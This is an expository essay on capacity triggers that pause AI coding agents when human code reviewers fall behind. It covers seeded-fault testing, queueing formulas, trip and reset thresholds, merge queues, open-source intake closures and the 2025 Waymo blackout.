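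Judging individuals takes far longer. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted images each screener must see before differences in scores mostly reflect ability rather than luck. For a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between scores is real, screeners needed 93 to 189 images over the four years studied. For 0.9, the level the researchers consider ideal when a result affects someone's job, they needed 357 to 728. Each reviewer in the team of six would see about two seeds every three days and would need more than six months to reach even 93. The team should therefore use seeds to judge its review process, not its members. This would also ease Mitchell and colleagues' concern that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could turn into performance ratings.

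The number of images needed at the airport rose partly because screeners were finding more than 90% of them by the end, which left little difference between good and average scores. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but the data can't show whether that was enough to prevent recognition.

Planted images can also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to notice. The researchers estimate that without these flaws the miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The choice of bags had a larger effect, as the detection rate was about 10 percentage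 points lower when they left out bags with simple contents.

For a software team, this suggests that matching the difficulty of real faults matters more than making each seed look perfect. The team's own past faults are a good source of seeds, as long as the reviewers don't remember them. Reid and colleagues suggest first establishing the right answer to past cases with plenty of time and resources, then replaying those cases. The gap between that answer and what reviewers catch under their normal load is a direct estimate of what they miss. Reviewers might still recognize a seeded change by an unfamiliar author or a missing link to a planned task, so the team should also copy those details from real work.

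A reviewer who rejects every change will catch every seeded fault. The airport could not have detected this from its data, which had no usable count of false alarms. A software team can include some changes that it knows to be sound and count how many of them the reviewers reject. The merge system must also block every seeded change, even after a reviewer approves it, because a seeded fault is real code that could do harm if merged, unlike a bomb that exists only in an image.

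Seeding faults may also improve the detection it measures, because reviewers then see faults more often. Airports use planted images partly for this reason. But screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no planted image. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend continuing the tests with real items. The equivalent for code is to have a second reviewer re-examine a sample of ordinary changes.

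### A minimum set and a fuller one

A team of about six can manage with these signals:

- The backlog in hours, using fixed review times, divided by the daily review hours of the people present. This gives the expected wait in days.
- The age of the oldest waiting change of each type.
- Utilisation, using the same fixed times, so that hurried reviews don't appear as extra capacity.
- Median dwell time for routine and for hard changes.
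- One seeded error a day, which takes 12 minutes to review.

The first three signals can trigger the halt because they respond within a day or so. Dwell time gives a quick but ambiguous warning that reviews may be getting less thorough. At one a day, seeds accumulate too slowly to trigger a halt on the day something goes wrong. After three months the team has about 60 seeds, enough to estimate the detection rate to within 10 percentage points and decide whether its fixed review times are still realistic.

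An organisation with 60 reviewers and 1,200 changes a day can learn more from seeds. Seeding 3% of its changes gives it 36 results a day, or 50 in a day and a half and 250 in seven working days. The detection rate then updates quickly enough to trigger a halt by itself. The organisation can also track the shortest wait in each queue, as CoDel does, along with each agent's escalation and override rates, false alarms on sound changes, a weekly workload questionnaire and a sample of second reviews. It should calculate load separately for each area of expertise, because the average across 60 people can look manageable while the two who understand the payment system are days behind.

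## Setting the points at which work stops and resumes

A team that tracks its backlog and utilisation still has to decide which readings should stop the agents and which should let them restart. Queueing theory gives the expected delay at each level of utilisation, provided reviewers don't hurry.

### Why delay climbs near full utilisation

Consider one reviewer who receives changes at random times and whose review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. A handbook chapter by Gautam (2006), *Queueing Theory*, gives the average wait before a review starts. As a multiple of the average review time, it comes to

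ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is utilisation. The wait is 4 review times at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The denominator is the share of time the reviewer has free, and only free time lets a reviewer catch up after a cluster of arrivals. Going from 90% to 95% adds about 6% more work but halves the free time, so the wait roughly doubles.

Several reviewers who share one queue do much better, because a change waits only when all of them are busy. The table uses Gautam's formulas for the team of six from the earlier example, with an average review of 12 minutes. The waits include only the five hours a day when people are reviewing.

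| Utilisation | Changes a day for the team | Average wait, one reviewer alone | Average wait, six sharing a queue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 120 | 48 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 90% | 135 | 1.8 hours | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 142 | 3.8 hours | 35 minutes |
| 98% | 147 | 9.8 hours | 1.6 hours |

Sharing delays the steep part of the curve but doesn't remove it, and it helps less where only some reviewers can do the work. If the two people who understand the payment system were at 90% utilisation, a change would wait about 4.3 review times, or nearly two hours at 26 minutes a review.

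The formula assumes a particular amount of randomness. A correction by the mathematician John Kingman allows for more or less of it, and multiplies the single reviewer's wait by

(Cₐ² + Cₛ²) / 2,

where Cₐ is the standard deviation of the time between arrivals divided by its average, and Cₛ is the same ratio for review times. Both equal 1 in the basic formula. The team's mix of 6-minute and 26-minute changes is a little less variable than that (Cₛ² is 0.58), so the wait at 80% utilisation falls from 4 review times to 3.2.

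Bursts have a much larger effect. If agents submit changes in batches of ten to a single reviewer, changes wait an average of 26.5 review times according to Gautam's formula for batch arrivals, even though utilisation is still 80%. Having the agents submit each change as they finish it could therefore shorten waits considerably without adding reviewers.

The trip point should be above the backlog that chance alone produces. *An interpretable universal bound for multiserver queues via a leave-one-out technique* (Hong, 2025) proves an upper limit on the average backlog. With random arrivals and the widely varying review times assumed above, the average number of waiting changes is at most 1/(1 − ρ), however many reviewers there are. That is 5 at 80% utilisation and 20 at 95%. For the team's own mix of review times, the limit is about 1.7 times higher, or 8 changes at 80%. (An earlier bound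 of the same form had a constant of more than 10²¹, which made it too loose for planning.) If a team at 80% utilisation finds 75 changes waiting, chance is an unlikely explanation, and a large batch, like the morning submissions described earlier, is a more likely one.

All these formulas assume that review times don't depend on the length of the queue. Gautam notes that human servers typically speed up when more customers are waiting. A team near full utilisation may therefore have shorter waits than those in the table.

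### Trip and reset points for a team of six

Above 100% utilisation, the backlog has no stable average and simply grows. The team of six can check at most 150 changes a day. Suppose the agents start submitting 180, which adds 30 a day to the backlog. The team has chosen a trip point of 225 changes, or 1.5 days of work, and a reset point of 75, or half a day. (It should program these into the trigger as 45 and 15 hours of review, so that a shift towards harder changes counts.)

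The backlog grows from 75 to 225 changes in 5 days. If the agents then stop completely, the reviewers clear the excess 150 changes in 1 day. If the trigger instead throttles the agents to 90 changes a day, the backlog shrinks by 60 a day and takes 2.5 days to return to 75.

Both versions accept the same amount of work. With a full halt, the agents submit 900 changes in a six-day cycle. With the throttle, they submit 1,125 in seven and a half days. Either way the average is 150 a day, since the trigger adds no capacity. The choice of limits affects how long changes wait and how often the agents stop:

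| Trip point | Reset point | Days running | Days halted | Average backlog | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 225 | 75 | 5 | 1 | 150 | 1 day |
| 225 | 195 | 1 | 0.2 | 210 | 1.4 days |
| 225 | 0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 112 | 0.75 days |
| 120 | 30 | 3 | 0.6 | 75 | 0.5 days |

The second row shows why the reset point should be well below the trip point. With a gap of only 30 changes, the agents stop every 1.2 days and changes wait longer. With no gap, the agents would stop at the 225th waiting change and restart a few minutes later, when a reviewer finished one. But a reset point of zero is too low, because the reviewers run out of work until the agents produce more.

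The longest acceptable wait sets one upper limit on the trip point. The backlog at which reviewers start to hurry sets another, which may be lower. The reviewers in the earlier example began to hurry when only 150 changes were waiting, so a trip point of 225 would never have fired. The limits in the last row of the table would suit that team better. If its agents submit everything in the morning, the team should measure the backlog at the end of the day.

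A backlog trigger also keeps the reviewers working at full capacity, since they always have at least half a day's work waiting. The team had planned for 120 changes a day to leave some slack. If the trigger keeps tripping for weeks, the team could restore that slack by capping the agents at 120 changes a day.

### Limits that make the overload worse

Badly chosen limits can create an overload where none existed. In *Achieving Rapid Recovery in an Overload Control for Large-Scale Service Systems*, Perry and Whitt (2013) simulated two call centres that take each other's calls when one queue grows too much longer than the other. Each centre had 100 agents and received 98 calls in the time an agent needed to handle one, so each could cope alone. But the simulation made the deliberately extreme assumption that agents took ten times as long to handle the other centre's calls.

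Perry and Whitt first set the limits very low, so that sharing began when the queues differed by only 10 calls. Each workforce then swung between serving almost entirely its own callers and almost entirely the other centre's, and both queues kept growing. They conclude that sharing should start at a higher limit. A review team could have a milder form of this problem if it borrows reviewers from another team at the first sign of a queue. The borrowed reviewers would work slowly on unfamiliar code while their own team fell behind and asked for help.

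Perry and Whitt also tested when to end the sharing. In a simulation with 1,000 agents at each centre, all the agents at one centre began on the other's calls. Waiting for all those calls to finish took about 21 times the length of a normal call. Waiting until only 10 remained before allowing help to flow the other way took about 9 times, so the last 1% of the calls accounted for more than half the delay. A reset rule that requires an empty review queue could cause a similar delay, because one change that is slow to review could keep every agent idle.

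### Air traffic alerts that flickered

Air traffic managers in the United States have had trouble with a limit that switches on and off. Their software predicts how many aircraft will be in each sector during each coming minute and compares that number with the Monitor Alert Parameter, the limit described earlier. Gilbo and Smith of the Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, and McKinney of the FAA report the managers' complaints in *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (2014).

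The software flagged a whole quarter-hour if the prediction exceeded the limit for a single minute, although controllers can usually handle one busy minute. The forecast changed every minute, and a difference of one or two flights could switch an alert on or off, which gave managers extra work for no benefit. The length of an alert also depended on whether the busy minutes crossed a quarter-hour boundary. Two busy minutes at 12:05 and 12:06 produced a 15-minute alert, but the same two at 12:14 and 12:15 produced a 30-minute one.

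The Volpe researchers proposed a rule with two settings. An alert starts after *a* overloaded minutes, which need not be consecutive, and ends after *b* normal minutes in a row. The count of overloaded minutes resets to zero if *b* normal minutes pass before it reaches *a*. In one example with both settings at 3, the new rule produced alerts of 11 and 3 minutes, while the old rule flagged the full half-hour.

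They also tried a weighted average. A flight due at 12:06 may well arrive a few minutes early or late, so the software spreads it over the neighbouring minutes according to the likely error. A one-minute spike then becomes lower and wider, and may never reach the limit.

In *New Ways of Looking at Sector Demand and Sector Alerts*, Gilbo and Smith (2011) replayed about 810,000 minutes of past sector forecasts under each rule. The forecasts exceeded the limit in 4,365 of those minutes.

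| Rule | Minutes flagged | Number of alerts | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing rule | 17,610 | 783 | 22 minutes |
| 3 on, 3 off | 4,007 | 518 | 8 minutes |
| 5 on, 5 off | 3,316 | 302 | 11 minutes |
| 8 on, 8 off | 2,508 | 143 | 18 minutes |
| Weighted average | 1,060 | 64 | 17 minutes |

The existing rule flagged four times as many minutes as were overloaded, and every alternative flagged far fewer. The number of alerts depended almost entirely on the "on" setting. Raising the "off" setting from 3 to 8 while leaving "on" at 3 reduced the number only from 518 to 513. The benefit also varied by sector. On one day in April 2010, the new patterns cut flagged time by 84% to 95% in one Boston sector but by only 22% to 46% in one New York sector.

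The replay measured how much quieter the alerts became, but not whether they became more accurate. Nobody compared the alerts with how busy the controllers actually were. The "8 on, 8 off" rule must have left at least 1,857 of the 4,365 overloaded minutes unflagged, and the weighted average at least 3,305, and some of those minutes may have mattered. Gilbo and colleagues later suggested showing the shorter clusters as "short-term alerts" in a different colour, because managers have to notice even one overloaded minute. In 2014 they had not settled which values of *a* and *b* to use, or whether to use the same values in every sector.

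A review team that reads its utilisation every hour could use the same rule. Simply requiring the overload to last is riskier, as Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, explains. In one of its examples, an alert fires only after ten minutes of continuous failure. A service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never sets it off, because the timer restarts after each failure. The Volpe rule would catch this pattern if *b* were longer than the five-minute gaps, but with "8 on, 3 off" it would also miss every failure.

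### Fixed, graded and predictive limits

A fixed limit is easy to explain and test, but it treats all loads on one side of it alike. *Self-\* overload control for distributed web systems* (2008) describes one for websites, in which a controller checks at regular intervals whether 95% of responses are fast enough. If they aren't, it turns away every new visitor until the next check, and otherwise it admits everyone. According to the paper, this on-off behaviour is unsuitable for workloads that vary a lot.

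A graded limit tightens as load rises. Suppose the team of six lets its agents submit 180 changes a day, minus 0.4 for every change already waiting. With 225 waiting, the allowance is 90 a day, the same as the throttle in the earlier calculation. But the backlog settles before that, at 75, where the allowance is 150 a day and matches what the reviewers can do. Changes wait half a day instead of a whole day, and the agents never stop.

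Because work continues smoothly and never halts, a chronic shortage of reviewers can go unnoticed. The allowance also stays high when reviewers skim, so the team would still need a fixed limit on utilisation, or a fixed minimum detection rate for seeded errors, as a backstop.

Google allows each service a monthly budget of errors and bases its response on how fast the service uses it. If a service uses 2% of the budget in an hour or 5% in six hours, an engineer gets an urgent call. If it uses 10% in three days, the problem goes on a list for the next working day. The equivalent for review would be to halt the agents when the backlog is growing by a day's work every day, and to send a manager a note when it is growing by an hour's work a day.

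Google also recommends checking two periods at once, one a twelfth as long as the other. A team might alert only when utilisation is above 100% over both the past six days and the past half-day. The long period shows that the overload has persisted, and the short one shows that it is still going on, so the alert ends soon after the overload does.

With a predictive limit, the team could halt the agents whenever the backlog is on course to reach 225 changes within two days. If the backlog grew by 30 changes a day, the limit would trip at 165. If an upgrade raised submissions to 300 a day, the backlog would grow by 150 a day and the limit would trip almost at once, whereas a fixed limit would trip only when the backlog reached 225. However, a forecast based on a single busy morning could halt the agents unnecessarily.

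Forecasts are more reliable for work that has already begun. Gilbo and Smith found that predictions of when a flight would enter a sector, made 45 minutes ahead, were typically off by about 4 minutes for active flights and 15 for proposed ones. A review team might likewise give more weight to tasks its agents have started than to tasks that are only planned. The Volpe researchers' most ambitious proposal was to calculate the probability that traffic would exceed the limit and to raise an alert when that probability passed a chosen percentage. This makes the uncertainty explicit, though someone still has to choose the percentage.

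### Weighing false trips against missed overload

The right percentage depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let F be the cost of halting the agents unnecessarily and M the cost of letting an overload continue. If p is the probability that the team is really overloaded, halting is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed overload does four times as much harm as a false trip, the team should halt the agents whenever the probability of overload is above 20%. If the two are equally harmful, it should wait until overload is more likely than not. A missed overload does more harm where the agents' actions take effect without approval, so the limit should be lower there. The harm from a false trip depends mainly on the loss from refused work, which a later section estimates.

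Google judges an alert by its precision (the share of alerts that point to a real problem), its recall (the share of real problems that set off an alert), and how quickly it starts and stops. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* says no rule can perfect all of these at once. The table shows the trade-off with invented figures for a team that had 12 real overloads in a year.

| Trip point | Overloads caught | False trips | Precision | Recall | Cost if a miss equals 4 false trips | Cost if a miss equals 1 false trip |
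| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 12 | 15 | 44% | 100% | 15 | 15 |
| 165 | 11 | 6 | 65% | 92% | 10 | 7 |
| 225 | 9 | 2 | 82% | 75% | 14 | 5 |
| 300 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 42% | 28 | 7 |

A trip point of 165 is best if missing an overload is four times as bad as stopping the agents by mistake, and 225 is best if the two errors are equally bad. A trip point of 300 might be popular because it never stops the agents by mistake, but it misses more than half the overloads.

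### Testing limits before they stop anything

A team can fill in such a table with real figures by replaying its own records. It needs to know each change's type, when it arrived, when a reviewer finished it and who was on duty. From these it can rebuild the backlog in hours and see when each candidate limit would have tripped the breaker.

The team also needs a separate way to tell which periods were real overloads. If it defines overload as a large backlog, a backlog trigger will pass the test automatically. Low detection of seeded errors is better evidence, and so are faults that a second reviewer finds in changes approved during those periods. The Volpe replay had no such check, so it gave the number of alerts but not how many were false.

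The replay has to account for how the halts would have changed the backlog. Suppose the records show 20 days at 180 changes a day, during which the backlog grew from 75 to 675. Comparing that backlog with the trip point shows one long overload starting on day 5, but with the trigger in place, the agents would have stopped on days 5, 11 and 17 and restarted a day later each time. The team should therefore remove the changes that would have arrived during each halt and recalculate the backlog from there. It should also choose the limits using one part of the records and test them on another. Otherwise, it may fit them to one unusual month.

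Some limits can never trip because they are set above the highest value the measure can reach. Google gives the example of a service with a 90% availability target. Even a total failure uses just 1.4% of its monthly error budget in an hour, so an alert set at 2% an hour would never fire. Testing the trigger with a simulated surge would expose this kind of mistake. Limits based on small numbers can trip too easily. With one seeded error a day, a limit on the daily detection rate would trip at the first miss.

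After the replay, the team can connect the trigger to live data and let it log each trip without halting anything. The New York Stock Exchange's warning levels of the late 1960s likewise led to no automatic action. At each trip, someone should record the readings and ask the reviewers what was happening, and a second reviewer should check a sample of that day's approvals. The team should do the same on a few randomly chosen days without a trip, because otherwise the trial can't reveal overloads that the trigger missed. Reviewers shouldn't see the log, in case it changes their pace.

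A trial like this can reveal broken data and frequent false trips, but it gives little information about rare events. A team with 12 overloads a year would expect about two in an eight-week trial. Even if those 40 working days passed without a false trip, the true false-trip rate could plausibly be as high as 7% a day, or about 18 a year. The team should decide beforehand how many false trips it will accept. A manager should also be ready to stop the agents by hand, because the reviewers have no automatic protection during the trial.

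Logging also can't show how people and agents will respond to a real halt. Agents might store up changes and submit them all at the restart, which would push the backlog past the trip point again. The team can test for this by first letting the trigger throttle one low-priority agent, then extending it to the others if the backlog falls as the replay predicted.

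## Deciding what stops and what keeps running

When the trigger trips, work is usually spread over several stages. Suppose the team of six has reached its trip point of 225 changes waiting for review. Its agents have another 40 tasks in progress, and 30 approved changes are waiting for final tests. The team can stop work at any of these stages.

| What stops | Half-finished work | Effect on reviewers |
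| --- | --- | --- |
| New tasks | Agents finish their 40 tasks and submit them | Load falls after a short delay |
| Finished work taking effect | Agents carry on, and the 30 approved changes wait | Load does not fall |
| Low-priority agents | Paused agents save their tasks, and the others carry on | Load falls by the paused agents' share |
| Everything | All 40 tasks stop partway, and the 30 approved changes wait | Nothing new arrives |

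Stopping only new tasks is usually the best default because it wastes no work, but the backlog overshoots the trip point. If the agents quickly finish the 40 tasks already running, the backlog could reach 265, and the reviewers would need 1.3 days instead of 1 to bring it down to the reset point of 75. If the team can tolerate a backlog of at most 225, the trip point should be 185.

Holding back finished work helps when approvals are doubtful. If reviewers have been skimming, the team can keep the 30 approved changes out of the codebase and recheck some of them. This won't reduce the backlog unless the team also stops new tasks, because the agents are still writing. Holding work back matters most where agents act first and people review later, because it stops unchecked actions from taking effect.

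Pausing low-priority agents, as Reid and colleagues suggest, works only if those agents produce enough of the load. If they submit 60 of the 180 changes a day, pausing them leaves 120, and the backlog returns to 75 in five days. If they submit only 20, the backlog keeps growing by 10 a day. The paused tasks also go out of date as the other agents change the code around them.

Stopping everything is the quickest option, but it does the most damage to unfinished work. An agent that is drafting code can save the draft, but one that has moved half of a customer database to a new format may leave both halves unusable. Each kind of task therefore needs a safe state, in which it can wait without causing harm. The database agent would have to finish the move or undo it before stopping.

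Trunk's *Settings and configurations*, the manual for a commercial merge queue, describes two ways to halt the queue. A "draining" queue accepts no new changes but merges those it already holds, which suits a planned freeze. A "paused" queue accepts and merges nothing but keeps its order. In both, tests that have already started run to the end.

### How a merge queue rations testing

Two changes can each pass their tests and still break the code when combined. A merge queue prevents this by testing each change together with those ahead of it. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes the steps:

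1. A developer adds a change that has passed the required checks, which often include a colleague's approval. The queue normally works in order of arrival.
2. The queue makes a temporary copy of the codebase containing the new change and every change ahead of it, and asks the test system to check the copy.
3. If the tests pass, the queue merges the change along with those ahead of it.
4. If a change fails or its tests take too long, the queue ejects it and makes new copies, without it, for everything behind it.

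A Trunk administrator can cap the number of simultaneous builds at anywhere from 1 to 100, and can separately limit how many changes merge at once. GitLab's *Merge trains* describes a similar system that tests up to 20 changes in parallel by default and lets any number wait behind them. Trunk can also test several changes as one batch to save computing time. If the batch fails, Trunk splits it to find the change that caused the failure.

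Ejections cause a lot of retesting in a long queue. If each of 20 changes has a 5% chance of failing, there is a 64% chance that at least one fails (1 − 0.95²⁰), and every change behind it needs testing again.

Uber's SubmitQueue reduces these delays by preparing for failures. Suppose changes A, B and C arrive in that order and affect the same code. The system can test A alone, B with and without A, and C with A, B, both or neither, which makes seven builds in all. Ten such changes would take 1,023 builds, so SubmitQueue predicts which builds it will need and runs only the most likely ones. If A has a 90% chance of passing, for example, there is a 90% chance that the system will need the build of B that includes A.

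*CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Uber's system for testing code changes used to abandon 40–65% of builds when more promising ones appeared. The new version skips builds that are unlikely to be needed. It also lets a small change overtake a large one if the small change gets the same test result with and without the large one. Uber's use of testing resources fell by about 53%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by 37%.

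Uber had earlier tried halting one class of work. Its engineers submitted about 50 changes an hour to one codebase, and a single change to a widely used library could delay the rest for an hour or more. Uber therefore kept large changes out of the queue at peak hours. Waiting times improved immediately, but large changes were also the most likely to cause outages, and landing them after hours meant fewer people were around to fix problems. Some engineers had to get up early to deploy them. Uber dropped the restriction after it spread the tests over many machines, which cut an hour of testing to about ten minutes. A team that halts its agents by day and lets their work through at night could have the same problems, and adding reviewers is harder than adding machines.

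These merge queues ration machine testing, and they eject a change mainly because it fails a test or conflicts with another. Human review normally comes earlier. The queue gets shorter if overloaded reviewers slow down, because fewer approved changes reach it, and longer if they skim, so its length is a misleading sign of how well they are coping. GitLab's system also ignores new review comments once a change has joined the queue, even if the project normally requires someone to resolve every comment before merging. A limit on human review has to act before the merge queue, when an agent starts a task or submits a change. *Agentic SDLC at Uber* (Medisetty and Huda, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the company's pull requests now involve agents.

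### Caps on open work

Kanban, a method that grew out of Toyota's factories, caps the number of items open at each stage, so once a stage is full, nobody starts a new item until an old one leaves. Suppose the team of six allows 150 open changes, including those the agents are still writing. The reviewers finish 150 a day, so by Little's law a change takes one day on average from the start of the task to the verdict. Each verdict lets an agent start one more task, which keeps the agents at the reviewers' pace. The backlog can't exceed the cap, because the cap already counts the changes being written.

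Like a backlog trigger, the cap works better when measured in hours of review (30 in this case) than in items, and the team still needs seeded errors to detect skimming. Changes that nobody is working on also count toward the cap. If 50 of the 150 places are taken by changes waiting for the two reviewers who understand the payment system, only 100 are left for everything else, so the payment system should have its own cap.

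Closing a codebase for a fixed period, often called a code freeze, is cruder than capping work in progress because it doesn't depend on how busy the reviewers are. It is useful before a release, when any change is a risk. An open-source project can't cap work in progress, though, because it can't tell outsiders when to start, so it can only refuse what they send.

### Projects that closed their intake

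Several projects did so in 2026. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) explains that contributing once took enough effort to filter out people who weren't seriously engaged, but that contributions now arrive in large volume. The month that post appeared, GitHub added settings that let a project restrict pull requests or turn them off, according to CodeNote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*.

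The closures had different causes:

- The note-taking app Joplin gave the plainest capacity reason. Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* cites "limited review and maintenance capacity" and says the project will close newcomers' changes without review. One reader objected that even unfinished changes had been useful to people who copied them into their own versions.
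- The drawing tool tldraw began closing all outside pull requests automatically after an influx of poor AI-written ones. Its founder, Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, stressed that he uses AI to write code himself and that detecting it misses the point. He confirmed the policy five months later, as Latent Space's *PR not welcome* reports, and by then he also cited changes in how his team works and in code security.
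- The browser project Ladybird stopped accepting public pull requests in June. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, attributed this to a tighter development process and a clearer security model before its first release, so it is weak evidence of reviewer overload.

The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and many other devices. On January 31, 2026, the project stopped paying for reports of security flaws, which its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), called "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting" in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. But by late May it was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). In early June, Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* described a "tsunami of high quality vulnerability reports", and the project already had 13 confirmed flaws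 to announce with its next release.

Stenberg (2026) then announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3. The project would still take ordinary bug reports and code changes, and customers with paid support kept their full service. It also moved its next release back two weeks to leave time for any backlog. At least three other projects, libexpat, ImageMagick and OctoPrint, decided to take a break too, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 20, 2026*.

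*What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that the maintainers felt relief within days and used some of the time to review code changes that security work had crowded out. Other open issues and pull requests still piled up more than usual, but the maintainers later brought them back to normal levels. The rules for organisations that assign official numbers to security flaws required curl to respond to some critical ones within 72 hours. Stenberg relied on the body above curl to step in if necessary, and it never had to.

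At more than one report a day, the closure should have held back at least 33 reports. The maintainers feared that these would all arrive when it ended, but Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* counted only seven in the first week, one of them a confirmed flaw of low severity. That is about the usual number, so there was no sign of a surge. By early September, however, the project had an "extensive queue", most of it from the security company Aisle, and had paused its assessments for a few days to prepare a release (Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*). The following release was due to fix 22 flaws, one of them serious enough for the project to bring the date forward (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

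The July closure gave reviewers a rest but did not change how fast people could find flaws. It ended on a fixed date rather than at a reset point, which suits a team whose main problem is exhaustion rather than a backlog.

Any halt also needs an exception for urgent work. GitHub's merge queue lets a change move to the front, but this forces a rebuild of every change in progress. GitLab by default lets anyone with permission to merge skip the queue, but a project can restrict this to owners or forbid it entirely. The team of six could reserve 3 of its 30 daily review hours for urgent work during a halt, enough to review 15 average changes.

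### Limiting inflow without judging content

"Flow-by-Flow", which Naito proposed in August 2026, limits the flow of submissions without judging their content, because admitting only good submissions would require someone or something to judge them first. People would use up the hours the limit should protect, while an AI can make mistakes, and submitters can learn to please it.

The system estimates the work a submission will need from things a computer can count, such as the pages, claims and references in a patent application. It divides each count by the median for past submissions, raises any result below 1 to 1 so that a low count can't offset a high one, and multiplies the results. An application with three times the median number of pages, twice the median claims and half the median references scores 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. An institution can also give some counts more weight.

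Each verified person may send in a set number of submissions per period. Submissions within that allowance and below a threshold score go straight to the review queue. The rest require a person to give up time. In Naito's example, the submitter waits at an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold. With a threshold of 2, the submission above would require a six-hour wait. Naito doesn't recommend this version, because it would be hard on people who are disabled or live far away, and offers it only to show that such a rule is possible.

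A separate cap limits reviewers' hours, say to 100 a week, and unfinished submissions carry over to the next week. This protects reviewers even if the scores are wrong, since a difficult submission just takes more of the 100 hours. But the backlog still grows if the institution admits more than 100 hours of work a week.

Nobody has tried the full design. In Naito's simulation, it delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone, but most of that advantage disappeared if submitters learned to evade the score within about six years. Limits per person were the more robust part, as long as running them didn't take resources away from review. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. On its own, such a limit encourages people to put more into each submission, which is easy to do with AI.

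A company that runs its own agents needs less of this machinery because it can tell them to stop. It could still use the hours cap and give each employee an allowance for their agents. Otherwise, one person with 50 agents could fill the queue for everyone.

### When stopping is unsafe

On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (Nusca, 2025) describes cars that stopped where they were and blocked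 intersections.

Each request for review had halted a car in traffic, where it obstructed other cars, including other robotaxis. A code change, by contrast, can wait in a queue for a day without getting in anyone's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry's standard for a "minimal risk condition", the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue, needs a minimum requirement. He says a car that pauses in an active lane when a human driver would not has not reached that condition. He also speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays get steadily worse. If one robotaxi is blocking three others, the assistants should answer its request first.

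Waymo then paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park (the safe state), and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday evening. A capacity trigger on the queue of requests could have stopped new rides earlier and sent empty cars to park while the assistants could still answer requests from the other cars. The threshold would have to be low, because a car needs time, and possibly an assistant's help, to reach a parking space.

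Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) later reported that on February 17 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. Assuming a request takes 30 seconds, an assistant can keep up with 43 cars as long as each asks no more than about once every 21 minutes. If every car asked every five minutes, the assistants would have more than four times as much work as they could handle. A blackout in one city affects only part of the fleet, but the example shows how quickly a rare event can overload a team that is large enough on ordinary days.

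### Halting or asking for less review

After the blackout, Waymo also reduced its cars' need for confirmation checks, which it said dated from its cautious early deployment. It began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively".

This may well have been right. Let q be the chance that an assistant prevents an accident by answering a request, H the cost of that accident, c the cost of each minute a car stands still, and W the wait in minutes. Asking is worthwhile only if

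q × H > c × W.

Suppose one request in 1,000 prevents an accident that would cost $10,000, and a car blocking a lane costs $2 a minute. Each check is then worth $10 on average, so it pays off if the answer comes within five minutes. If a long queue pushes the wait past that, the check does more harm than good, even if it makes sense on a quiet day.

q probably also rises in a blackout, when streets are chaotic and cars meet situations they rarely see. A rule that reduces review whenever reviewers are busy could therefore remove it when it is most useful. Waymo's account doesn't include how often assistants corrected a car's choice, so outsiders can't tell how useful the discarded checks were. Halting in a safe state avoids much of this trade-off, because a parked car does little harm while it waits.

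A team can reduce the number of requests without reducing oversight, though. If someone confirms once that a district has lost power and tells every car, the cars no longer have to ask at each intersection. If a coding agent wants to make the same edit in 200 files, a reviewer could check the rule behind the edit and a sample of the results. A team should make such changes on a calm day rather than while the queue is growing, and should first look at how often reviewers overruled each type of request.

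### Using a capacity trigger with a harm trigger

A capacity trigger doesn't replace a harm trigger, because agents can cause damage while reviewers have plenty of time. The two also call for different halts:

| | No harm seen | Harm seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load within the limit | Keep running | Stop the agents involved, hold back their approved work and investigate |
| Load above the limit | Stop new tasks and let reviewers catch up | Bring all agents to a safe state and recheck approvals made during the overload |

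An incident can cause an overload by itself. If two of the six reviewers leave their usual work to investigate, the remaining four can check at most 100 changes a day. At the planned 120 a day, utilisation rises from 0.8 to 1.2. The harm trigger should therefore also cut the number of new tasks, without waiting for the backlog to reach its trip point.

Each trigger needs its own restart condition, and the agents should resume only when both conditions are met. Otherwise, an agent could restart because the queue is short, even though nobody has fixed its fault. This is a real risk because the queue shrinks quickly once the agents stop.

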